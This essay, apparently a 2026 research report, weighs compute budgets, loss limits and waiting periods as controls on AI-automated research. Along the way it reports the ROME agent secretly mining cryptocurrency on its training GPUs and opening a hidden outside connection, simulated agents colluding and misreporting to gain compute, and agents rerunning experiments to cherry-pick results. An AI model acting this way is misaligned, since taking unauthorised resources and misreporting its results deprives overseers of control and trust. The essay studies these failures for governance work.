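The number of requests may be a bigger problem than their quality. A researcher with 12 agents that each make one request an hour would receive 96 requests in an eight-hour day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take the whole day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that use by what it would cost at list prices. If requests also doubled every month, a reviewer who now spends one hour a day on them would need eight hours a day in three months.

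Under that pressure, reviewers will probably start to approve requests by default and look closely only at unusual ones. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants expected human oversight to decline as AI does more of the research, because people would have less time for review, fewer outputs would be easy for them to understand, and competition would push companies to move fast.

This was expert opinion rather than measurement, but OpenAI has noticed a related change. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves time, but it also gives a second person fewer chances to learn what an experiment is for.

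### How agents behave when they share compute

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which several agents compete for a small supply of cheap GPU hours and can pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue. Two agents could end up fast-tracking each other, although nobody had told them to cooperate. The others then faced slower or unaffordable service, and some jobs could remain unfinished. Another simulation examined misreporting, in which an agent with privileged information omits or distorts facts to improve its own payoff and other agents act on its report.

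Telling the agents to behave fairly was often not enough when unfair behaviour still benefited them and nothing enforced the rule. However, each agent in these competitive simulations had its own reward. A company could remove some of the reason to compete by giving all its agents a common objective, but judging each agent by the success of its own project would bring that reason back.

Agents can also overload a shared resource without trying to outdo one another. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents repeatedly decide whether to request a limited resource. A simple strategy is to request it at random, with a probability that makes average demand equal to capacity. The agents tended instead to look for patterns in the last five to ten rounds. Because they reasoned similarly, many of them made requests at the same time, even when they had different "personalities".

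Suppose ten agents share five chips. If each agent randomly requests a chip half the time, average demand is five chips and actual demand is usually close to that. If all ten follow the same pattern, average demand can still be five, but all ten might request a chip in one round and none in the next. Half the requests would then fail, and the chips would be idle half the time.

Agents can also ask for too little. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents didn't fully use the available capacity even when shared records showed that it had increased. In one experiment, each agent had a private random number. If the shared records showed a success with one type of request, the instructions told agents with numbers below 0.22 to make the other type. Otherwise, agents could use their own judgment. In a group of nine, this rule assigned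 about two agents to the other type on average, but the rest could also choose it. A company therefore can't correct its agents' requests by assuming that they always ask for too much.

### Cryptocurrency mining on training chips

The most serious documented misuse of compute by an agent involved ROME, a model that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write and run software. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

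The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to its training and, in one instance, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, though it was not asked to do either and did not need to for its tasks.

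The team then created training examples of safe behaviour in similar situations. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also put tighter restrictions on the model.

A compute budget wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent was using chips that the team had assigned to its training. A scheduler that counts chip-hours would have recorded an ordinary training job. The firewall raised the alarm because mining sends traffic to the outside world. If an agent used its chips for an unapproved experiment inside the company's network, it might not send any such traffic.

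### Do most goals favour gaining resources?

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects ROME to an older argument in AI safety that powerful AI systems will tend to share certain "convergent instrumental goals", because achieving them helps with almost any mission. Gaining resources is a standard example, since more compute would help an agent design drugs, train language models, or play chess.

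The argument applies even to an agent that doesn't value chips for their own sake. Suppose an agent runs *n* experiments, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, and its reward is the best score. The expected best score is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 10 experiments give 0.91, 20 give 0.95 and 100 give 0.99. Each additional experiment raises the expected best score, though by less than the one before. If there is no penalty for using compute, the agent has no reason to stop asking for more. If each experiment deducts 0.001 from its reward, the agent does best to stop at 31, because a 32nd would raise the expected best score by less than 0.001.

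Whether today's agents behave this way is less clear. The argument assumes that an agent pursues its goal consistently and is willing to take chips without permission. Training could make either assumption false.

Agents may also use too much compute through ordinary over-persistence, which means continuing an assigned task after a sensible person would have stopped or asked for help. The Modal agent fits this description well. It kept raising the time limit because it was stuck on a bad fix, and it gave up all its chips when it had finished, which an agent trying to collect resources wouldn't do.

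ROME's behavior is harder to explain. Mining cryptocurrency didn't help with its assigned tasks, so it wasn't just trying too hard at them. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools during RL training, but it doesn't identify a goal that the cryptocurrency would have served. The agent may have been trying common uses of GPUs that it could have learned about from its training data. Evidence that an agent took extra chips and used them for its task, or hid them for later, would support the resource argument much more strongly.

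The two explanations also imply different responses to a firm limit. An over-persistent agent may waste effort trying to get past it, but would have no reason to continue once the task was finished, however that happened. An agent that generally seeks resources would have reason to look for other accounts or machines, or to make a more persuasive request, even after finishing.

### Limits that an agent can't change

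For either kind of agent, the most dependable remedy is a hard limit enforced by software the agent cannot alter. *TideSand* (2026) describes such a scheduler for the ordinary processors on which agents run their tools. Separate software between the model and the tools lets light actions, such as reading a file, through immediately, but holds commands that might need a lot of computing until the scheduler has capacity.

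The scheduler predicts how much compute each command will need and reserves that amount, instead of the full allocation in the agent's settings. The agent never writes a request, so it can't exaggerate one. But the scheduler can't determine whether a command is worth running. If the scheduler bases its predictions on past use, an agent could also get larger reservations by wasting processor time. Ghodsi and colleagues similarly described users at a search company who added useless loops to their programs.

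A hard ceiling can also stop useful work. If Modal had capped its agent at 200 chip-hours, the agent would have had to stop before it finished, although most of its work was going well.

Expiring grants are more flexible. If Modal had released the compute in four instalments of about 60 chip-hours and required a person to approve each one, the failed runs would have used up a whole instalment, and the agent would have had to explain why it needed another. Expiry also means that work stops if the reviewer isn't paying attention, whereas on an open-ended grant it would continue until someone objected. But reviewers get even more requests, so a company should probably require frequent renewals only for large grants.

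Separate accounts let people see what each agent used and stop one agent without stopping the others. *HiveMind* (2026) describes 11 agents that shared one account for access to a model, with no scheduler. Three crashed because of connection errors, which wasted about 135,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The other eight survived because their requests happened not to coincide. *HiveMind* proposes managing agents as an operating system manages programs, by giving them budgets and priorities and admitting new requests only when there is capacity.

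Separate accounts can create a loophole if agents can start other agents. An agent with a budget of ten chips could start ten subagents with ten chips each and so control a hundred more. To prevent this, each subagent's chips have to come out of the budget of the agent that started it.

A company could also charge each account for compute. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies agents under the Kelly mechanism, which divides a resource in proportion to bids. If three agents bid 1, 1 and 2 for 100 chips, they get 25, 25 and 50. An agent that exaggerates its need must pay more, so a bid can be more informative than a written request.

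But if all three agents halve their bids, they get the same chips for half the price, which gives them a reason to keep bids low together. If they all make the same low bid, the company learns nothing about whose work is more valuable. The charge also has no effect unless it reduces something that the agent's training has taught it to pursue.

Audits of past requests address the question of value more directly. After an experiment, a reviewer can compare what the agent promised with what it found, which reduces the agent's information advantage. In the earlier example, thoroughly checking five of the 96 daily requests, at half an hour each, would take two and a half hours, much less time than a quick look at all of them. Huang and colleagues include auditing among the measures that could enforce a rule when warnings fail.

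Audits work only if the company cuts the grants of agents whose requests turn out to be inflated, and keeps records that the agents can't edit. The ROME team worked out what had happened by comparing firewall alerts with its own system logs, so it didn't have to rely on the agent's explanation. But by the time an audit finds a bad request, the agent has already used the compute, so audits suit small, routine requests better than a single large one.

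## How much more research can agents draw from a fixed compute budget?

A fixed grant of 16,800 chip-hours a week can support a growing amount of research. If agents find a way to test each idea with half the compute, they can test twice as many, which makes the company's limit half as strict. They can do this without breaking any rules, and most companies would welcome it.

### Ways to save compute

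Researchers often test a change by training a "ladder" of small models of increasing size, with and without the change. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the full model. If the training data grow in proportion to the model, training compute rises with the square of the model's size. Models at a tenth, a twentieth and a fortieth of full size then together take about 1.3% as much compute as the full model, or 2.6% for both versions.

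They usually extrapolate pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage.

A ladder can still use a lot of compute. OpenRSI, which is building tests for research agents, lists a sample task with models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One run takes 18,432 H100-hours, which is more than a project with 10% of a 1,000-chip cluster gets in a week.

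Small tests also miss much of the gain from better algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each one contributed, and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other papers that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

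Some of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* repeats the paper's figures comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17.

Another way to save compute is to stop poor runs early. Suppose an agent is comparing 16 designs, and a full run of each takes 80 chip-hours, or 1,280 in total. The agent could train all 16 for 10 chip-hours each, continue the best four for another 30 each, and finish only the best one. This takes 320 chip-hours, a quarter of the compute for 16 full runs, but the agent may drop a design that starts slowly but would have finished best. OpenAI's agents already check on training runs, but their success rate doesn't measure how much compute this saves.

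Agents can also choose better experiments. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* treats an agent as a search through possible solutions. A "greedy" agent tries to improve its best solution so far, while an "evolutionary" one works from a varied collection of them. In tests on machine learning competitions, performance depended heavily on how well the search strategy suited the kinds of changes the agent could make. A company may therefore get more from its chips by changing how an agent searches, without improving the model.

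Modal's agent combined several of these savings on its own. It explored possible designs in 68 experiments, which took only about 14 of its 238 chip-hours because it ran each on a single chip and kept full-scale tests for the best designs. It saved more by rewriting the compression step for a GPU.

Finally, a company can save compute on the agents' own inference by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and using the small one for routine work. Epoch AI guesses that this can make compute several times as effective. But small models lose some abilities more than others. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with about a fifth as many active parameters, scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%.

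The part of the budget that agents can't shrink limits the gain from all of these savings. If a quarter of a project's compute goes to full-scale tests that it can't replace, the project could do at most four times as much research, even if everything else used no compute.

### What agents achieve for a given sum

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure of how well agents spend a research budget. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human with a smaller budget, and less with a larger one.

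METR estimated how much human effort it takes to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight H100s as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them, had a language model estimate the effort behind each record, and concluded that cutting the time by another 1% takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

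METR then gave each of six models up to five days and $10,000 to work on the problem. The money had to cover both inference and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had horizons ranging from $600 to $3,300.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, kept pace with a person for the first $3,300 of spending, by which point it had made training about 1.3% faster. It finished at only about 1.5%, while a person with $10,000 would have reached 4%. The agents had mostly tried small adjustments to settings, which are easy to find but soon run out.

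The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Not all of the agents' work was useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

For a limit on compute, how the agents spent their money matters more than the horizon. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so an agent that spent $10,000 typically spent $7,000 to $9,000 of it on chips. For that, it achieved about as much as one or two typical human contributions. The two people METR interviewed each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and set 25 records between them, at about $300 per record. The agents therefore used at least ten times as much experiment compute per contribution.

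This comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips, which left them little reason to use the chips sparingly. METR expects a better setup to cut the cost a lot, but doesn't expect the agents to find many more improvements with it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more open-ended test, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new training method. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

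On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and part of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. For Claude Fable 5 it was 2%, according to the longer report of the same name (Owen, 2026).

Both agents used some of their compute to make weak results look better, by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best one. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. A manager who renewed compute budgets based on such reports would be rewarding chance variation.

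Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but didn't match its performance. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. The models therefore also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

The test covered a single task, and stronger models have come out since, but compute was probably not the main constraint on these agents. With twice the GPU-hours, they might only have searched for longer, and they would have lost little if their budget had been halved. A compute budget gives people less control over the pace of research when the agents lack good ideas.

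### What a larger token budget buys

Agents can also use compute to think for longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, varied the number of tokens an agent could use on a task. With ten times as many tokens, agents did about 25% better on software engineering tests. Around 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, so agents with a lower limit would have appeared unable to do them.

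AISI measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability. With 20 times as many tokens (50 million), they could complete tasks about seven times as long (14 hours). If task length changes smoothly between these two points, cutting a 50-million-token budget to a tenth would reduce the length of the tasks they could complete from 14 hours to about three.

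A company with 50 million tokens to spend could make one attempt at a 14-hour task or 20 attempts at two-hour tasks. The short tasks add up to more human work, 40 hours in total, but some research problems can't be broken into two-hour pieces. A low limit per task would put those problems out of reach even if the total budget were generous. One AISI exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

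Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that agents gain most when they can check their own work and recover from mistakes, for example by running code. A choice of research direction is harder to check, because it may take weeks of experiments to find out whether it was good. More inference may therefore help agents write an experiment more than it helps them decide which one to run.

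Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, and they also solve some tasks with fewer tokens. They do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, but on average each generation can do more with the same inference budget.

### How quickly a cap loosens

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes progress in software as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A company that cuts a compute budget by a factor *c* while efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year will get back to where it started after

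t = ln(c) / ln(g) years

At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, making up for a halved budget takes ln(2)/ln(6), or about 0.39 years. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests a yearly gain of 4.5 times, with about three times for pretraining alone, and there are rumours of ten times inside companies.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Budget cut to a half | Budget cut to a fifth | Budget cut to a tenth |
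|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 4.5 times | 5.5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 8 months | 12 months |

These times are how long the smaller budget takes to match what the full one could do on the day of the cut. A company that kept its full budget would also have improved by then, so the restricted company would still be 4.6 months behind. A single cut therefore causes a one-time delay. To hold ability constant at a sixfold yearly gain, a company would have to cut its budget by about 14% every month, from 1,000 chips to 167 after one year and 28 after two.

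The formula works best for a model of fixed ability, such as a repeat of last year's best model, and is less reliable for new research. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest training runs, better algorithms improve the model each experiment produces but don't let the company run more experiments. Barnett also found that the compute behind each new innovation has been growing by about 2.5 times a year, which makes a fixed cap stricter over time.

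### A cut also slows the recovery

A stronger objection to the table is that companies find better algorithms by running experiments, so cutting the experiments also slows the efficiency gains that would make up for the cut.

Tadepalli's function, L^0.55 × K^0.45, gives a rough estimate of how much a compute cut would slow efficiency gains, assuming their rate is proportional to research output. If people do the research, halving compute reduces output to 73% of its previous level, and the yearly gain falls from 6 times to 3.7 times. If agents do all the research and the cut also halves their inference compute, output falls to 50% and the yearly gain falls to 2.4 times.

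| | Gains continue at the old pace | People do the research | Agents do all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut to a half | 4.6 months | 6.3 months | 9.3 months |
| Budget cut to a tenth | 15 months | 3.6 years | 13 years |

The objection makes little difference if the cut in compute is small, but a company that made a large cut, say to a tenth of its compute, would lose most of its ability to find the improvements it needed to recover.

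The estimate of 13 years for the recovery is too long to take literally. It assumes that r, the returns to research effort, equals 1, so that the growing difficulty of finding ideas exactly offsets the gains from agents needing less compute to run. With an r of 1.5, near the middle of the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the recovery takes about nine years. The starting pace matters more. If automation had already made research ten times as fast, the recovery would take about 15 months instead of 13 years.

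The slower recovery also depends on where the gains come from. A company that cuts its own experiments can still copy new methods from published papers or train on the outputs of other companies' models (distillation). Epoch AI considered whether developers with a tenth of the leading companies' compute could catch up in these ways. It expects distillation to narrow the gap several-fold, but doubts that all the approaches together could make up for a tenfold difference, partly because the leading companies can copy too.

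Some efficiency gains also shrink when compute stops growing. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains one model with 10^25 operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. At that yearly rate, efficiency gains would take nine months to make up for a halved budget, instead of seven.

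Davidson expects the real difference to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. This is a reasonable guess for a company that holds its compute constant, but the difference could be larger after a tenfold cut, because methods the company developed for big models would lose some of their advantage on smaller ones.

### Why small training runs still need a lot of compute

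Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but figures he published on 4 December 2026 seem to make it less important. Algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders had usually overestimated the training compute.

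The two statements are consistent because better algorithms can account for most of the improvement in models even when the search for those algorithms takes far more compute than the final training runs. At 40% of an H100's rated speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that costs roughly $100 million to $200 million, or 1% to 2% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost in the third quarter of 2026. Customers use much of the rest, but even a modest share of it would pay for many experiments.

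The figure covers both pretraining and RL training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). According to a reply to that post, "most" doesn't rule out that the largest models used more. So 10^26 operations were enough for some frontier models in 2026, but the best one may have needed more.

We can't tell from Kaplan's account how fast algorithms would have improved with less compute for experiments. Anthropic's gains and the sixfold estimate, like the estimates of r, come from years when compute was growing fast. Merely freezing a research budget could therefore slow efficiency gains too.

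The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had accepted that figure as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25. A sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms would justify a tenfold reduction like this one about every 15 months. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The threshold would then have to fall faster, and each reduction would bring in smaller developers whose models are no more capable than those the law originally covered.

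## Do people have a stronger means of control than compute budgets?

A limit on chips or operations restricts research less as algorithms improve, so people who want to slow automated research have looked for other things to limit. Humans still set research goals, approve individual runs and decide which models may do research. They can also refuse to train or release models above a certain level of capability.

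| Control | Can people measure it? | Does it scale to thousands of experiments? | Where can work shift? | How fast does it act? | Does it tell safe from dangerous research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Yes, in chip-hours | Yes | To uses outside the budget | As soon as the scheduler applies it | No |
| Research goals | Hardly | Yes, but loosely | To other work that fits the goal | Over weeks | Yes, if agents follow the goal |
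| Approval of runs | Yes | Only for large runs | To runs too small to need approval | Before a run starts | Yes, if the reviewer understands it |
| Choice of research model | Yes, from usage logs | Yes | To older models | As soon as a new model exists | Only if someone classifies the work |
| Limit on capability | Partly | Yes | To abilities the measure misses | When a model nears the limit | No |
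| Release decision | Yes | No | To use inside the company | After most of the research | No, it judges a finished model |

A compute budget does best on the first two tests but fails the last, because it can't be used to separate safe research from dangerous research. The controls that can be used this way all require someone to understand the work, which is harder to do thousands of times a week.

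### Goals, approvals and releases

A research director can redirect thousands of experiments by stating a new goal in one sentence. But a goal such as "make training more efficient" leaves agents to choose almost everything else, and nobody can easily measure how closely they follow it. Goals also depend on budgets, because agents can't run experiments toward a goal without compute. OpenAI's research leaders communicate their priorities through the compute they give each project.

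Approving runs one by one lets people examine a project's work much more closely. The project with 10% of a 1,000-chip cluster could run 2,100 single-chip experiments a week. Spending half an hour on each would take 26 full-time reviewers. If the project ran 26 large experiments instead, one person could review them all in 13 hours.

A company could require human approval only for experiments that use more than a certain amount of compute, so compute would determine which experiments people review. Agents could avoid review by splitting some work into smaller pieces, but they couldn't split a test of whether a method works at scale.

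Release decisions come too late to control research. Toner and colleagues report that researchers often use new models before the public can, so a company could keep a model private for months while using it to help build the next one. Refusing to release a model protects customers and the public from it but does not stop the research.

### Pachocki's limit on loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting the models themselves, using pretraining loss. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

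In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that most other methods only make use of it. OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

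If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model, and would be about 50% in the range Pachocki is worried about.

That range may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

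Suppose developers agreed on a first limit of 0.70. Each company would test its models on held-out text and use small models to forecast the result of a planned run. A company that expected to reach 0.69 would have to stop the run early or postpone it. The limit would stay in place until researchers reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and then it would drop. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

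The number 0.70 is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't proposed a particular limit. Several OpenAI staff stressed that they weren't making a specific proposal, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

A loss limit has an advantage over a compute cap because it doesn't loosen when agents find a way to train the same model with less compute, and the company just reaches the limit sooner. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred loss to compute for roughly this reason, in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

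### Kaplan's three objections

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists all three.

The most serious problem with limiting models by their loss is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from RL training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss of 0.876 and scores only 137. A minimum loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

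Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same loss improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

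The limit would probably have more effect now than a few years ago. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but it has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan also objects that a company can change its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. For example, if a model gives the right word a probability of 25% and the word is one token, the loss is 1.39. If the company splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the model predicts the word as well as before.

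Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but it wouldn't stop a company from making its models look worse than they are.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require examining the company's training methods and data, which is much harder than counting chips.

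Kaplan also warns that a loss limit would push companies towards RL, which could be more dangerous. In RL training, a model can learn to earn rewards in ways its developers didn't want.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that companies could also keep looking for better pretraining methods while they wait. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a company that waited six months would have methods about 2.4 times as efficient when the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and add that someone could steal the methods before they are used.

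Compute restrictions create an overhang too, because a company can move its chips back to research. But cutting experiment compute also slows the search for new methods, so fewer of them accumulate. I expect this slowdown to matter more as agents take over the search.

Pachocki anticipated several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the gains made outside pretraining. He wrote that limits should use loss together with "other measurements". Kaplan goes further and proposes tracking a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others.

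These measures are closer to the danger, but they are harder to agree on. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration remained very uncertain even though METR staff had worked inside the company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A limit based on those abilities could lead to months of argument about whether a company had crossed it.

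Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, because even a flawed standard would give people more time and companies could improve it. They prefer restrictions that also slow the search for new algorithms. This seems right to me. I think a loss limit is a useful extra restriction on large models but a poor substitute for limiting research.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes restricting which models may do the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, external evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

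The speed limit is based on the idea that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor could do the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should do it.

Amodei suggests separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, but it could still use the model for other things, such as safety research.

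Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. Even if six more generations of Claude each had to wait 14 days, the waits would total only 84 days.

The delay would be shorter still, because research continues during the wait with the previous model and the same chips. Suppose agents do all the research labour and new models double the agents' productivity every six months. A 90-day wait would then hold their productivity to about 71% of what it would otherwise be. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research would slow by about 17%, the same as if experiment compute were cut by a third. A 14-day wait would slow research by 3%, about as much as a 6% cut in experiment compute.

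The six-month doubling time is invented, but the example shows an advantage of waiting periods. The faster models improve, the more a company loses by using an old one, so the restriction tightens automatically when progress accelerates. A compute budget, by contrast, loosens if agents keep getting more out of each chip.

The AI Futures Project modelled the proposal in more detail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

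| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland also considers another step Anthropic has taken, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks. In the model, this sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group behind them favours compute caps, but the comparison makes sense because a company loses very little research if its agents keep experimenting while a run is postponed.

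The first row of the table assumes that the wait applies to every improvement to a model, however small. Amodei's proposal covers only "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could update its research model in many small steps and argue that none of them counted. Someone would also have to decide which work improves future models, and a company could relabel that work just as it could relabel compute.

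Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the thinking behind the whole plan. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that good management and moderate caution are enough only for today's systems.

Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. He argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which encourages its rivals to race as well. He considers the safety standards at the "top" woefully inadequate, and notes that a company could also promote good practices from second place. He does agree with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should remain liable for harm.

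If Mowshowitz is right about the risks, a delay of two to five months is far too short, whatever causes it. That supports a longer wait as much as a different kind of limit. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait substantially, so its strength would depend mostly on whether the agency did so.

### The case for compute, and its blind spot

Loss limits, waiting periods and release decisions all leave some research running at full speed. Compute is different because every experiment and every agent needs it. It is also scarce, and companies already have people and software to ration it.

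Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar case in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Limiting only the models a company trains lets it keep accumulating better algorithms, so Stein-Perlman would limit the research itself, preferably with compute caps or, failing that, with a waiting period.

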